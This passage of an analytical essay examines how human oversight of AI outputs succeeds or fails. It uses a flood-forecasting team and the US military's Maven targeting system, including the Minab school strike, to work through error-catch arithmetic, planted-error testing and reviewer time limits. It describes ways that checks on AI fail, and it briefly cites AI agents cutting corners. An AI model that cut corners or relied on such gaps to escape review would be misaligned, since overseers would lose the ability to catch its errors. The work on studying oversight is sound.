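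The commander doesn't need to understand the model fully, since Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to reduce the risk in question. *Position* (2026), a paper on human-centred AI, proposes the term "Cognitive Integrity Threshold" for the least understanding of a task that a person must keep for their oversight to be meaningful, and argues that familiarity with a tool's interface does not provide that understanding. On that view, a few nights on the embankment would prepare the commander better than a course in the mapping software. Her understanding may also fade. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) asks when a lawyer who only reviews contracts drafted by AI would lose the ability to notice a strategic omission, and a commander who only reads briefs could similarly lose her ability to judge floods.

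The officer can help the commander without sending her the map by including a prediction she can check before the decision becomes irreversible. The officer could write, "If the map is right, the Mill Lane gauge will pass 1.3 metres by 20:30. It read 1.1 at 19:30." At 20:30 the commander needs only the gauge reading to see whether the forecast is going wrong.

Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through, and exhaustion or boredom can prevent this. A better brief won't do much for a commander in her nineteenth hour on duty, so this condition depends on how shifts are scheduled.

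Even a conscientious person can lack fitting intentions. If the commander's superiors judge her by how quickly she clears the streets, every question she asks the officer counts against her. Sterz and colleagues add that people who have to file a report after overriding an output may let a doubtful one stand. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists among its oversight principles that overriding should not harm anyone's career. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that more reliable AI can make it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee it.

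Together, the officer and the commander may meet conditions that neither meets alone, because only the officer knows much about the forecast and only the commander can stop the plan. Gaube and colleagues accept that several people can share oversight, but they define it as a deliberate activity, which means that somebody must assign it. When they applied their framework to a hiring process, they found a risk that two formally designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. A written division of work would help the flood team. The officer could check the map against the gauges and the crews' reports, and the commander could check whether the plan still makes sense if the main uncertainty turns out badly.

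### How many errors reach action

Suppose a share $e$ of the model's outputs contain an error, meaning a mistake that a person could have found at the time, such as a map that shows a street as dry because of bad drainage data. A 30 per cent forecast of flooding is not an error just because the river floods.

If the officer catches a share $c_1$ of the errors, then $e(1-c_1)$ of all outputs get past her with an error in them. If the commander catches a share $c_2$ of the errors that the officer missed, the share of all outputs that are wrong and lead to action is:

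$$e(1-c_1)(1-c_2)$$

The table applies this to 1,000 outputs, 50 of which contain errors. The catch rates are illustrative and do not come from any study.

| Situation | Officer catches | Commander catches of the rest | Errors that reach action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both check well | 60% (30 of 50) | 60% (12 of 20) | 8 |
| Commander sees only the brief | 60% (30 of 50) | 10% (2 of 20) | 18 |
| Officer is also tightly coupled to the model | 30% (15 of 50) | 10% (3.5 of 35) | about 32 |

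A manager can easily overestimate $c_2$ by testing the commander on errors in general, because the commander sees only the errors the officer missed, which are likely to be harder. Suppose 30 of the 50 errors are obvious and 20 are subtle, and that each woman, working alone with the full evidence, would catch 90 per cent of the obvious ones and 15 per cent of the subtle ones. Each would catch 30 of the 50, or 60 per cent. But the officer leaves 3 obvious errors and 17 subtle ones, and the commander catches only about 5 of these 20. About 15 errors reach action, almost twice as many as the 8 in the table.

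The formula also shows which improvement helps most. Raising the officer's catch rate from 60 to 70 per cent cuts the number of errors from 18 to 13.5, while raising the commander's from 10 to 20 per cent cuts it only to 16. If both improvements need the same resources, an organisation should start with the officer's gauges and deadlines.

A better model helps less if people check it less carefully. If the model made one error in 100 outputs instead of one in 20, there would be 10 errors in 1,000 outputs. If the officer caught 30 per cent of them and the commander caught 10 per cent of the rest, about 6 would be acted on, only slightly fewer than the 8 that careful checkers would miss with the worse model.

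The formula leaves out the officer's own mistakes, such as writing "likely" for a 30 per cent chance. If she misreports 2 per cent of the 950 correct outputs, that adds 19 wrong briefs. A commander who catches 10 per cent of those lets 17 through, almost as many as the 18 errors from the model. The officer can therefore prevent as much harm by translating outputs carefully as by checking them.

### Correct outputs that people reject

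A checker who rejects everything catches every error but is useless. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out four outcomes for airport security, depending on whether a bag contains a prohibited item and whether the officer thinks it does. A false alarm at the airport leads to a second search of a harmless bag, while one in the flood team leads to a delayed evacuation or another run of the model.

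Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the shares of correct outputs that the officer and the commander wrongly reject from those that reach them. The share of all outputs that are correct and that one of them rejects is:

$$(1-e)\left[1-(1-f_1)(1-f_2)\right]$$

If the officer and the commander each wrongly reject 5 per cent of the correct outputs they see, the officer rejects about 48 of the 950 and the commander about 45 of the remaining 902. A commander with a catch rate of 10 per cent therefore stops 2 errors but also rejects 45 correct outputs. Her check is worthwhile only if an error that reaches action does more than about 23 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. If a better brief raised her catch rate to 60 per cent, she would stop 12 errors for the same 45 wrong rejections, and an error would need to do only about four times as much harm.

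Comparing the share of errors a reviewer catches with the share of correct outputs she rejects can also reveal a check that works no better than chance. A commander who refused one plan in ten at random would catch 10 per cent of the errors, but she would also reject 10 per cent of the correct plans, so her catch rate alone would not show whether her review helped.

Wrongly rejecting a warning is sometimes more serious than wrongly accepting one. Rejecting a correct flood warning leaves people in the flood's path, whereas accepting a false one gives them an uncomfortable night in a sports hall. Wrong rejections are also hard to notice, because when the officer discards a warning, the commander gets no brief about it and has nothing to question.

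### Three ways to organise the check

The commander could read every output herself. This would remove the officer's translation errors, but it would also remove the officer's knowledge of the care home and the closed bridge, and it would take a lot of time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four groups of computer scientists and psychologists to check an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often checked every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were small and the time limit was artificial, but a commander with an hourly map and a dozen other calls to make would face similar pressure.

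She could rely on the brief alone, as the Dutch police managers did with their slides, or rely on it for most decisions and also look at a sample of raw outputs. The next table continues the illustrative example under the optimistic assumption that she samples one output in ten and catches 60 per cent of the remaining errors in that sample.

| Arrangement | Errors that reach action | What the commander is likely to miss |
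|---|---|---|
| Reads every output, with no intermediary | 20 if she catches 60%, 35 if she is rushed and catches 30% | Local facts that the officer would have added |
| Relies on the brief alone | 18, or about 32 with tight coupling | Mistakes in the brief, and outputs that the officer dropped |
| Relies on the brief and samples raw outputs | 17, or about 30 with tight coupling | Most of the errors outside the sample |

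Sampling the model's outputs mainly helps the commander see how the officer translates them, because she can compare each one with the brief. If the officer writes "likely" for a 30 per cent chance on the map, she will see the mismatch. She will also see warnings that never became briefs, as long as the sample comes from the model's complete list of outputs. Sampling barely reduces the number of errors from the model, though. A map based on bad drainage data can look perfectly normal, so she still needs other evidence to catch that kind of error.

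Somebody other than the officer should choose the sample, and most of it should be random. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, some participants liked to focus on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which would give a misleading picture of the system. Others looked at borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses. The commander could add a few outputs of this second kind, such as maps of small, steep streams, but she should count them separately from the random ones. She should look at each raw output before the brief and note what plan she would expect.

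Sampling is probably the best of these arrangements for a team that produces many outputs, because it takes little effort and lets the commander see things that the brief cannot show her. For the few decisions that could kill people, she should see the raw output every time, along with the officer's brief.

### Green's case against human oversight

Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people mostly cannot do the checking that governments expect of them. Of the 41 policy documents Green examined from around the world, 20 restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful" but did not define that word precisely.

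Green argues that restricting solely automated decisions does little, because an agency can add a person who approves everything. Giving people discretion often makes matters worse. Police officers in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and tended to be harsher towards Black defendants than white defendants with the same risk score. Measures meant to make oversight meaningful also have a poor record. In some experiments, explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, and seeing a model's workings made people worse at detecting its mistakes.

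Those last results suggest that making a brief longer may not fix it. A page about how the flood model reached its forecast might make the commander more confident without making her better at telling a good forecast from a bad one. A gauge reading or a prediction she can check is safer, because she can use it to test the model.

Green also points out that agencies contradict themselves when they adopt algorithms because they predict better than people, and then ask people to correct the predictions. The promise of human oversight makes a poor system look safe to adopt, and if something goes wrong, leaders can blame the person overseeing it.

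Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed. They point to cases where people did catch errors, including one from a study of child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that Green also cites as an exception. They urge critics not to dismiss human oversight before it is clear what would make it effective. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) gives a different reason to keep people involved, which is that AI agents can misread a goal, lose track of context or cut corners as an ordinary part of how they work. This shows that someone needs to catch these failures, but it isn't evidence that people are able to.

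The contradiction Green describes is less serious when the checker has information the model lacks. A planning officer who predicts floods less accurately than the model can still catch its errors if she knows about a blocked culvert that isn't in its data. Much of Green's evidence comes from people who tried to improve on an algorithm's prediction using roughly the same facts as the algorithm. The evidence also comes mostly from people who saw the algorithm's output themselves, so it does not establish how well a commander would do with only a brief. The experiments on automation bias have the same limitation.

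Green's point about poor systems is harder to answer, and the error formula supports it. Green reports that Detroit's police chief said the city's facial recognition system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Suppose two people checked 1,000 of its matches and each caught 60 per cent of the errors that reached them, without rejecting any correct match. They would let through about 154 wrong matches and 40 correct ones. About four out of five of the remaining matches would still be wrong, so no plausible brief would make the system safe to act on.

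Green would keep people involved in decisions, but an agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, and get public approval before using the algorithm. Developers would first test the arrangement on ordinary people in a laboratory, then on the professionals who would use it, and the agency would keep monitoring it after adoption. Sterz and colleagues also want empirical studies of oversight, so they and Green disagree less about what to do next than about the likely results. Green assumes that oversight doesn't work until somebody shows that it does, which seems right when the decision-maker never sees the algorithm's output.

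### Why agreement and override rates prove little

Most organisations already have some figures on how often people accept or override a system. These are cheap to collect, but they don't show whether people catch errors. Imagine two officers who each handle 1,000 outputs, 50 of which contain errors. Both reject 30 outputs, so both agree with the model 97 per cent of the time:

| | Outputs rejected | Errors among them | Catch rate | Correct outputs rejected |
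|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 30 | 30 | 60% | 0 |
| Officer B | 30 | 1 or 2 | about 3% | 28 or 29 |

Officer A is a good checker, while the 30 outputs Officer B picked are no better than a random selection. Their manager can't tell them apart by their override rate. He could conclude that both trust the model too much, or that both are doing well because the model is usually right.

A high override rate is no more reassuring. Green describes official guidance that treats a decision as fully automated if the person agrees with the algorithm too often, which implies that people should disagree regularly. The American judges did so, but their overrides often made decisions worse. If a manager set an override target of 10 per cent, officers who caught all 50 errors in 1,000 outputs would still have to reject 50 correct ones to reach it. Sterz and colleagues note that people in badly designed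 jobs may also override outputs just to feel needed.

A sudden change in the override rate is still worth investigating. If overrides fall from 6 to 2 per cent in the month after a new deadline, the officers may have stopped checking, or they may have had less to override because the desk fixed the drainage data. Only a count of missed errors can distinguish these explanations.

### Measuring catch rates with planted errors

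The team could not reliably measure the officer's catch rate by waiting for real errors and counting how many she caught, because errors are rare and nobody finds out about many of the ones she misses. With one error in every 20 outputs, a random sample of 100 would contain about two missed errors if her catch rate were 60 per cent and three or four if it were 30 per cent, which is far too few to tell the two rates apart.

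A checklist avoids this problem because it does not count errors. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, give example items, such as whether the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. The commander could pass every item without ever having caught a wrong forecast. Empirical tests instead measure whether overseers detect errors and intervene, but they require time and expertise, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for instance by running a test where the checklist result is unclear.

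Airport security officers search X-ray images for guns, knives and bombs that almost never appear, and people are worse at finding things that are rare. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored image of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag. The system records whether the officer finds it and gives the officer feedback, which real bags rarely provide. Under EU rules, officers at many airports must retrain and pass a test before screening bags again if their catch rate falls below a minimum. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average catch rate of 88 per cent at one European airport.

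That figure measures how well officers find projected weapons, which may differ from how well they find real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers rate 600 of the images. About 34 per cent had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. These problems affected 65 per cent of images in which the software had added the weapon to loose items in a tray, but only 8 per cent of those with a bag. Officers could learn to look for signs of editing instead of weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues still consider the method useful, because about two-thirds of the images seemed realistic.

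The flood team could plant errors in a similar way. The best errors to plant are the model's own past mistakes, because an invented one, such as water flowing uphill, would be too easy to catch. Before the test, the team has to decide what counts as a catch. "The map has Mill Lane dry, but the drains there are backing up" would count, but not "Treat the forecast with caution," which an officer could write on every brief.

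The officer and the commander need separate tests. To estimate $c_1$, the desk gives the officer altered maps and checks whether she reports or corrects the problem. To estimate $c_2$, the desk gives the commander briefs containing errors that an officer actually missed, since those are the errors the commander would face in practice. Both tests should include plenty of correct outputs. Otherwise, the desk can't measure wrong rejections, and people will search harder than usual because they find errors so often.

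### How much a test can show

Suppose the officer catches 24 of 40 planted errors. Her observed catch rate $\hat{p}$ is 60 per cent, but a different set of 40 errors would probably have given a different result. A common way to calculate a 95 per cent interval for $n$ tests is Wilson's formula, with $z = 1.96$:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

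With $\hat{p} = 0.6$ and $n = 40$, this gives an interval of about 45 to 74 per cent. If the commander catches 10 per cent of the remaining errors, between about 12 and 25 of the 50 errors in 1,000 outputs would be acted on. The figure of 18 in the earlier example is the middle of this wide range. The interval accounts only for chance variation, so it would be misleading if the planted errors were easier to catch than real ones.

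Forty tests are enough to detect a large change. If the officer caught only 12 of 40 after a year of tighter deadlines, the interval would be about 18 to 45 per cent, which would be strong evidence that her checking had worsened. But 40 tests can't reliably distinguish an officer who catches 24 from a colleague who catches 28, so a manager shouldn't use them to rank staff. Narrowing the interval to five points on either side would take about 370 tests.

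Rare errors make a test more realistic but much slower. If the team writes 60 briefs a month and one in 20 contains a planted error, it will take more than 13 months to reach 40 planted errors. Several officers can pool their results to get an answer sooner, but the figure will describe the team as a whole.

### Running tests safely

An airport officer who misses a projected gun puts nobody in danger, because there is no gun in the bag. But if the planning officer misses an error planted in a flood map, crews could go to the wrong street. The safest option is to replay old storms on quiet days, with the officer writing a brief and the commander approving a plan that nobody carries out. However, people who know they are in an exercise may check more carefully than they would on an ordinary night.

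A test during live work requires a controller who knows about the planted error and can stop the test. The controller keeps the correct map ready and receives the commander's approval before it goes to the crews. As soon as the commander has decided, the controller reveals the error and gives her and the officer the correct map. If the controller can't be reached, the test doesn't go ahead. The team should also rule out tests whenever the river is above an agreed level or the delay could affect a real decision. In practice, this limits live tests to routine forecasts, so the team will still need tests based on old storms to find out how people check under pressure.

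The controller must also check the true output for real errors, because nobody else will see it during the test. Altered maps need a hidden label in the records so that nobody later uses them to train the model or plan an evacuation. The desk should never confirm beforehand whether a strange map is a test. If it did, the officer might learn to ask the desk instead of looking at the gauges, or assume that a real error was another test.

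Staff should know that they will be tested and how the organisation will use the results, but not when the next test is due. They should get feedback on each error they miss, and the organisation should change the job if there is a pattern of misses. If officers catch 70 per cent of planted errors with an hour to work and 30 per cent with twenty minutes, the remedy is a later deadline. Punishing individual misses would encourage people to reject anything doubtful, which would raise the catch rate but also delay more correct warnings.

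The team will also have to repeat the tests. Langer and colleagues note that it is hard to say how often, because a new version of the system or a change of staff can make old results unreliable. After a major update to the flood model, the desk should also replace its collection of planted errors. The new version may no longer make the old mistakes, and officers who have learned to recognise those could score well while missing the new ones.

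## Leaving enough time to check in military targeting

An officer who catches most planted errors when she has an hour may catch few when she has twenty minutes, and staff who prepare air strikes can have far less time than that. The US military uses AI in targeting through Project Maven, which it started in 2017. The project's main product is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the project, describes the system in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* as "Google Earth for war". White dots on its map carry details such as coordinates, what is at the location and whether it is friend or foe. The system has more than 25,000 accounts across the US military. American forces used it in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, and the public record of that war shows some of what can happen to human checks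 when the work leading up to them gets faster.

### Who stands between Maven and the commander

Maven began as an aid for intelligence analysts who were searching drone footage frame by frame. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Maven's chief, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor, wanted to send the AI's results directly to operations, the people who plan and carry out attacks, bypassing the intelligence side. This shortened the chain, but it still contains intermediaries. An explainer on Newsmax describes a Pentagon demonstration in which Maven turned a detected threat into a targeting workflow and gave a commander options. Someone has to decide whether the detection is right before those options are useful.

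CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, from a Washington research centre, divides the work on a new target into identifying it, validating the identification and developing an attack package. In simplified form, four roles affect whether a wrong target gets through:

| Role | What they can check | What they need from others |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analyst | Whether an image or report supports the label on the map, and how old it is | Evidence held in other databases |
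| Targeting staff | Whether the target fits the operation's aims, and whether its file is consistent | The analyst's identification |
| Civilian-harm team | Who lives, works or studies there, and whether a less dangerous option exists | A request for their view, early enough to matter |
| Commander | Whether the proposal makes sense, and whether the others did their checks | Nearly all of the facts |

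Experienced analysts have sometimes been better than the software at distinguishing objects. In an early case Manson describes, Microsoft found it too hard to train algorithms on finer categories and settled for "people" and "vehicles". Drone screeners could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket. Manson stresses that the algorithms have improved since then, but a correct detection still leaves a lot to decide.

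In a 2019 raid in Syria, for example, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed near the Islamic State leader's compound, according to *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars (Shabibi, 2026). The ground commander called in an attack, although the detection did not establish who was in the vehicle. A survivor named Barakat later said that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. His friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

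### Targets processed and targets struck

Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 afterward, according to Manson in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). These figures describe the system's capacity, and Manson does not define "process", which might mean anything from placing a dot on the map to completing a file.

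The number of targets struck is much lower. CSIS reports that US forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, and that the pace settled at 300 to 500 a day after the tenth day. Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM* (2026) puts the total from US Central Command, which ran the campaign, at more than 7,800 by 18 March, the nineteenth day. That is an average of about 410 a day, which is consistent with the CSIS figures. The administration's total of 11,000 on day 32 implies that the pace then fell to about 250 a day.

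Other counts use different units. Airwars notes that in the war's first week Israel's military announced that it had dropped more than 5,000 bombs and, a day later, that it had carried out 2,500 strikes. One target may take several bombs, so these totals aren't comparable with the American ones.

The gap between 5,000 and 400 doesn't show that people reject more than nine in ten of the system's suggestions, because 5,000 is a capacity, and a processed target may be a duplicate or may wait for weeks. The first day's targets also need not have come from that day's output, since CSIS says US forces were working from Central Command's long-standing target list. For those targets, a checker mainly had to establish whether old information was still true.

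Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came round to it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, without seeing much of why the system had flagged them. This looks like automation bias, although it is one man's experience and accepting a potential target does not authorise a strike. His clicking was more dangerous if the next person assumed he had checked the targets, because then perhaps nobody checked them.

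### How many minutes each case gets

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a team has to review 400 cases a day and that a proper review takes ten minutes. That is 4,000 minutes, or about 67 hours of work. For $N$ cases a day at $t$ minutes each, with reviewers who can each give $h$ hours, the team needs

$$\frac{N \times t}{60 \times h}$$

people. With eight-hour shifts this comes to 8.3, so the team needs nine reviewers who never stop for a meal, a handover or a question. If those take two hours of each shift, it needs twelve.

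The same calculation shows how much time each case gets when the staff is fixed:

| Cases a day | Nine reviewers, eight hours each | Five reviewers, eight hours each |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10.8 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 1,000 | 4.3 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| 5,000 | 52 seconds | 29 seconds |

If the five spent ten minutes on each case, they would finish 240 a day and leave 160 for the next. After a week they would be 1,120 cases behind, and the information in the waiting files would be getting older. But people under pressure are more likely to shorten the review than to let the queue grow, and a short review is recorded with the same tick as a long one.

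Missed errors rise faster than the number of cases, because extra volume also lowers the catch rate in the error formula. For example, if 2 per cent of cases are wrong and reviewers catch 60 per cent of the errors among 400 cases, about three get through. If the volume rises to 1,000 cases and hurried reviewers catch only 30 per cent, 14 get through, which is more than four times as many errors for two and a half times the workload.

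Average caseloads also understate the time needed on the busiest days. A team staffed for 400 cases would need 21 full shifts of staff time to give 1,000 cases ten minutes each. Commanders' time is limited too. Spending one minute on each of 400 proposals would take a commander six hours and forty minutes.

One of Palantir's own claims implies less than ten minutes of human time per target. Its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in an interview rebroadcast by Democracy Now! that 50 to 100 people took six months to plan about 1,000 targets in the 2003 Iraq war. In the Iran war, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Working day and night, that person would have had about ten minutes per target, and in two ordinary working weeks, less than two and a half. Sankar sells the software and may have been counting only part of the work, so his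 claim is weak evidence of how long anyone spent. It does show that he regards so little human time per target as an achievement.

### Whether faster analysis leaves more time for review

The US military maintains that commanders always make the final call. Its Central Command says that AI cuts some processes from days or hours to as little as seconds. These statements are compatible if staff use the hours they save on searching to check what they find. Speed can also be valuable in itself. Manson describes a mobile Russian missile launcher that Ukrainian forces hit in 2022, 18 minutes after US intelligence located it for them. It might have driven away during a long review.

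Whether the time saved goes to checking depends on how many targets the staff handles. In another illustration, a staff has 100 working hours a day. Without the software, the staff handles 100 targets a day, spending 50 minutes gathering information on each and 10 minutes checking it. The software cuts the gathering to five minutes.

| Situation | Minutes per target | Gathering | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
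| 100 targets, without the software | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| 100 targets, with the software | 60 | 5 | 55 |
| 400 targets, with the software | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| 1,000 targets, with the software | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The argument is sound as long as the number of targets rises less than fourfold. Past that point, each target gets a shorter check than it did before the software, although a human still decides on each one. Whoever sets the number of targets therefore determines whether the tool makes review better or worse, and the difference can be large in either direction.

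Manson thinks staff are losing the ability to verify and cross-check. On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in Iran for Newsmax's explainer. A record of the minutes spent on each target would settle much of the argument. Without such a record, the most detailed evidence comes from a strike that went wrong.

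### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab, southern Iran. More than 150 people died, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Its account of the causes comes from anonymous officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who could share only part of what they knew. They said the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026), but in late September the Pentagon still had not released them and said the incident remained under investigation.

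The officials describe a series of small failures that began years earlier. The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images from 2017 showed walls and entrances separating it from the compound, and images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. A US analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them, but according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, the analyst used a system that was not connected to the main database for developing targets. So the observation never reached the people who prepared the strike.

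The remaining failures happened shortly before the strike. The administration wanted an overwhelming assault, which left less time to finalise targets. Preparing target lists could take staff hours in earlier conflicts, but with Maven they did much of that work in minutes, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm teams, and none of their members reviewed the site. Some Central Command staff relied heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

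So Maven did play a part, because people relied on it for a check that it did not perform. No public evidence shows that it malfunctioned or chose the school as a target. Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing indicated a fault in its software. That is compatible with what the officials said, since the software may have worked as intended while the staff and the company each left the job of finding outdated information to the other.

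It is unclear whether more time would have saved the school. A person with a recent image and ten minutes would have had a fair chance of noticing a football pitch. But staff had reviewed the building in the years after 2019, without the pressure of a war, and had not updated the main database. Nobody outside the investigation knows what Maven displayed for the site or how long anyone looked at it. Most plausibly, haste removed the last chances to catch an error that slower reviews had already missed.

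After the strike, Palantir added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. Software has an advantage at this volume because it can recheck every target on a list, while people get tired. But a tool that read only the main database would not have found the 2019 note either, and there are no public figures on how many bad targets the new tools catch. Staff who already expected too much of Maven may also expect too much of the new checks.

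Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime, and the US has not publicly accepted responsibility.

### What happened to civilian harm in Somalia

One error, however terrible, cannot show whether AI makes targeting more or less accurate overall. In November 2026 Shabibi tried to answer that question for Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven in December 2017, by comparing Airwars's records of alleged US strikes in the two years before and after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) sets out the figures:

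| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the rise in deaths. At the earlier rate of about 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. This would explain 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 reflect more deaths per strike. The change in the share of harmful strikes is uncertain, because one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine, and a difference of this size between two such small groups could easily arise by chance.

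In March 2017, President Trump also signed a directive that designated parts of Somalia as areas of "active hostilities". The previous rules mostly limited US forces to targeting suspected members of the armed group Al Shabab whom they judged to be threats to the United States. The directive let them kill anyone they deemed a member, with less coordination between agencies beforehand, according to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*. Shabibi also says that the US dropped a requirement for near certainty that civilians would be safe, moved approvals to lower ranks and used more contractors. Any of these changes could raise both the number of strikes and the harm per strike, even without AI.

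The looser rules were already in force for the last nine months of the "before" period, so a better test would compare those months with the ones after Maven arrived. That test would still be weak, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used Maven. Shabibi accepts that this makes it almost impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

The death counts depend on whose reports one accepts. *US Forces in Somalia*, an earlier Airwars summary, estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 from the better-supported reports, while US forces have confirmed five. The November minimums total 104 for just four years, more than the summary's low estimate for the whole campaign, so they presumably include less certain reports or later revisions.

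The comparison therefore doesn't show that Maven caused the deaths. It is some evidence against the claim that AI made strikes safer, because a large improvement in accuracy should have been visible unless the looser rules hid it. Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The models were also an early generation, and the systems of 2026 may be much better at recognising what is in an image, but they would still have needed a current record to identify a building in Minab as a school.

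### Capping the volume, adding checkers and sorting cases

When there are more cases than reviewers can check, an organisation can limit the cases, add reviewers or give some cases more time than others. If it does none of these, it is choosing to let reviewers shorten every check to keep up.

A cap limits the number of cases to what reviewers have time to check. Nine reviewers who need ten minutes per case can handle 432 cases in an eight-hour day, so any further cases wait until the next day. Pressure to lift the cap is greatest on the day when it matters most. A staff officer would struggle to refuse a president who wants 1,000 targets hit in a day, and staff can also get around the cap by filing four buildings as one target. Waiting is also risky, because a missile launcher that nobody strikes may fire. Someone senior enough to defend the cap should be responsible for it, and any exception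 should come with a written reason and the number of minutes of review that each case will lose.

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary from Foreign Policy In Focus, argues for a different kind of limit, a pause with an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. The pause would stop a campaign from repeating an error the next day, but it would not help the people already harmed, and it would give commanders a strong reason to dispute whether harm had occurred.

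Adding checkers protects the time per case without reducing the number of cases, but it takes many people. Spending ten minutes on each of 5,000 cases a day would take 104 eight-hour shifts. New staff also need training, and a war or a flood may be over before they finish. Even trained staff would have added little at Minab if they had relied on the same database, which listed the school as a military compound. One person assigned to look for civilians, using different sources, would have helped more. The Pentagon had been cutting posts of that kind, which are easy to cut because their successes are strikes that didn't happen.

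Sorting lets reviewers spend the most time on the cases where an error would do the most harm. With the same 67 hours, they could spend an hour on each of the 40 most dangerous cases and about four and a half minutes on each of the other 360. If the sorting is right, this is a far better use of the time than spending ten minutes on every case.

If staff had sorted targets by their database entries in the Minab case, a site listed as a military compound would probably have gone into the quick pile, because the database lacked the information that should have sent it for a long review. A system's confidence score has the same weakness, since it may be high when the data are consistent but out of date. It is safer to sort by how many people could be hurt if the record were wrong, and to treat a record as doubtful when nobody has recently confirmed it from another source. Reviewers should also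 fully check a random sample of the quick pile, because finding schools there would show that the sorting rule is wrong. Checking one case in ten would mean 36 cases and, at ten extra minutes each, six more hours of work.

I would set the number of targets sent for checking before adding staff or sorting the targets carefully, because otherwise the people sending them can use up any time those measures free by sending more.

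The flood team could then see whether its arrangement is working by logging when the planning officer opens each forecast and when she accepts it. A long gap doesn't prove that she checked anything, but if the usual gap falls from ten minutes to forty seconds during a storm, the commander should know before approving the next plan.

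## Assigning responsibility for the result

If a storm evacuation goes wrong, an investigator will probably look at the log and see that the planning officer accepted a forecast after forty seconds. Accepting it that quickly looks like negligence when the log doesn't show who set her deadline, how many other forecasts were waiting or whether she could have refused to pass this one on.

An organisation can get blame wrong in two opposite ways. It can blame the intermediary, whose name is on the brief, although she controlled little of what happened. Or everyone involved can blame someone else, so that nobody answers for the result.

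### Too much blame and too little

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish, the anthropologist who also studied the nurses at Duke, defined a "moral crumple zone" as a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system's reputation.

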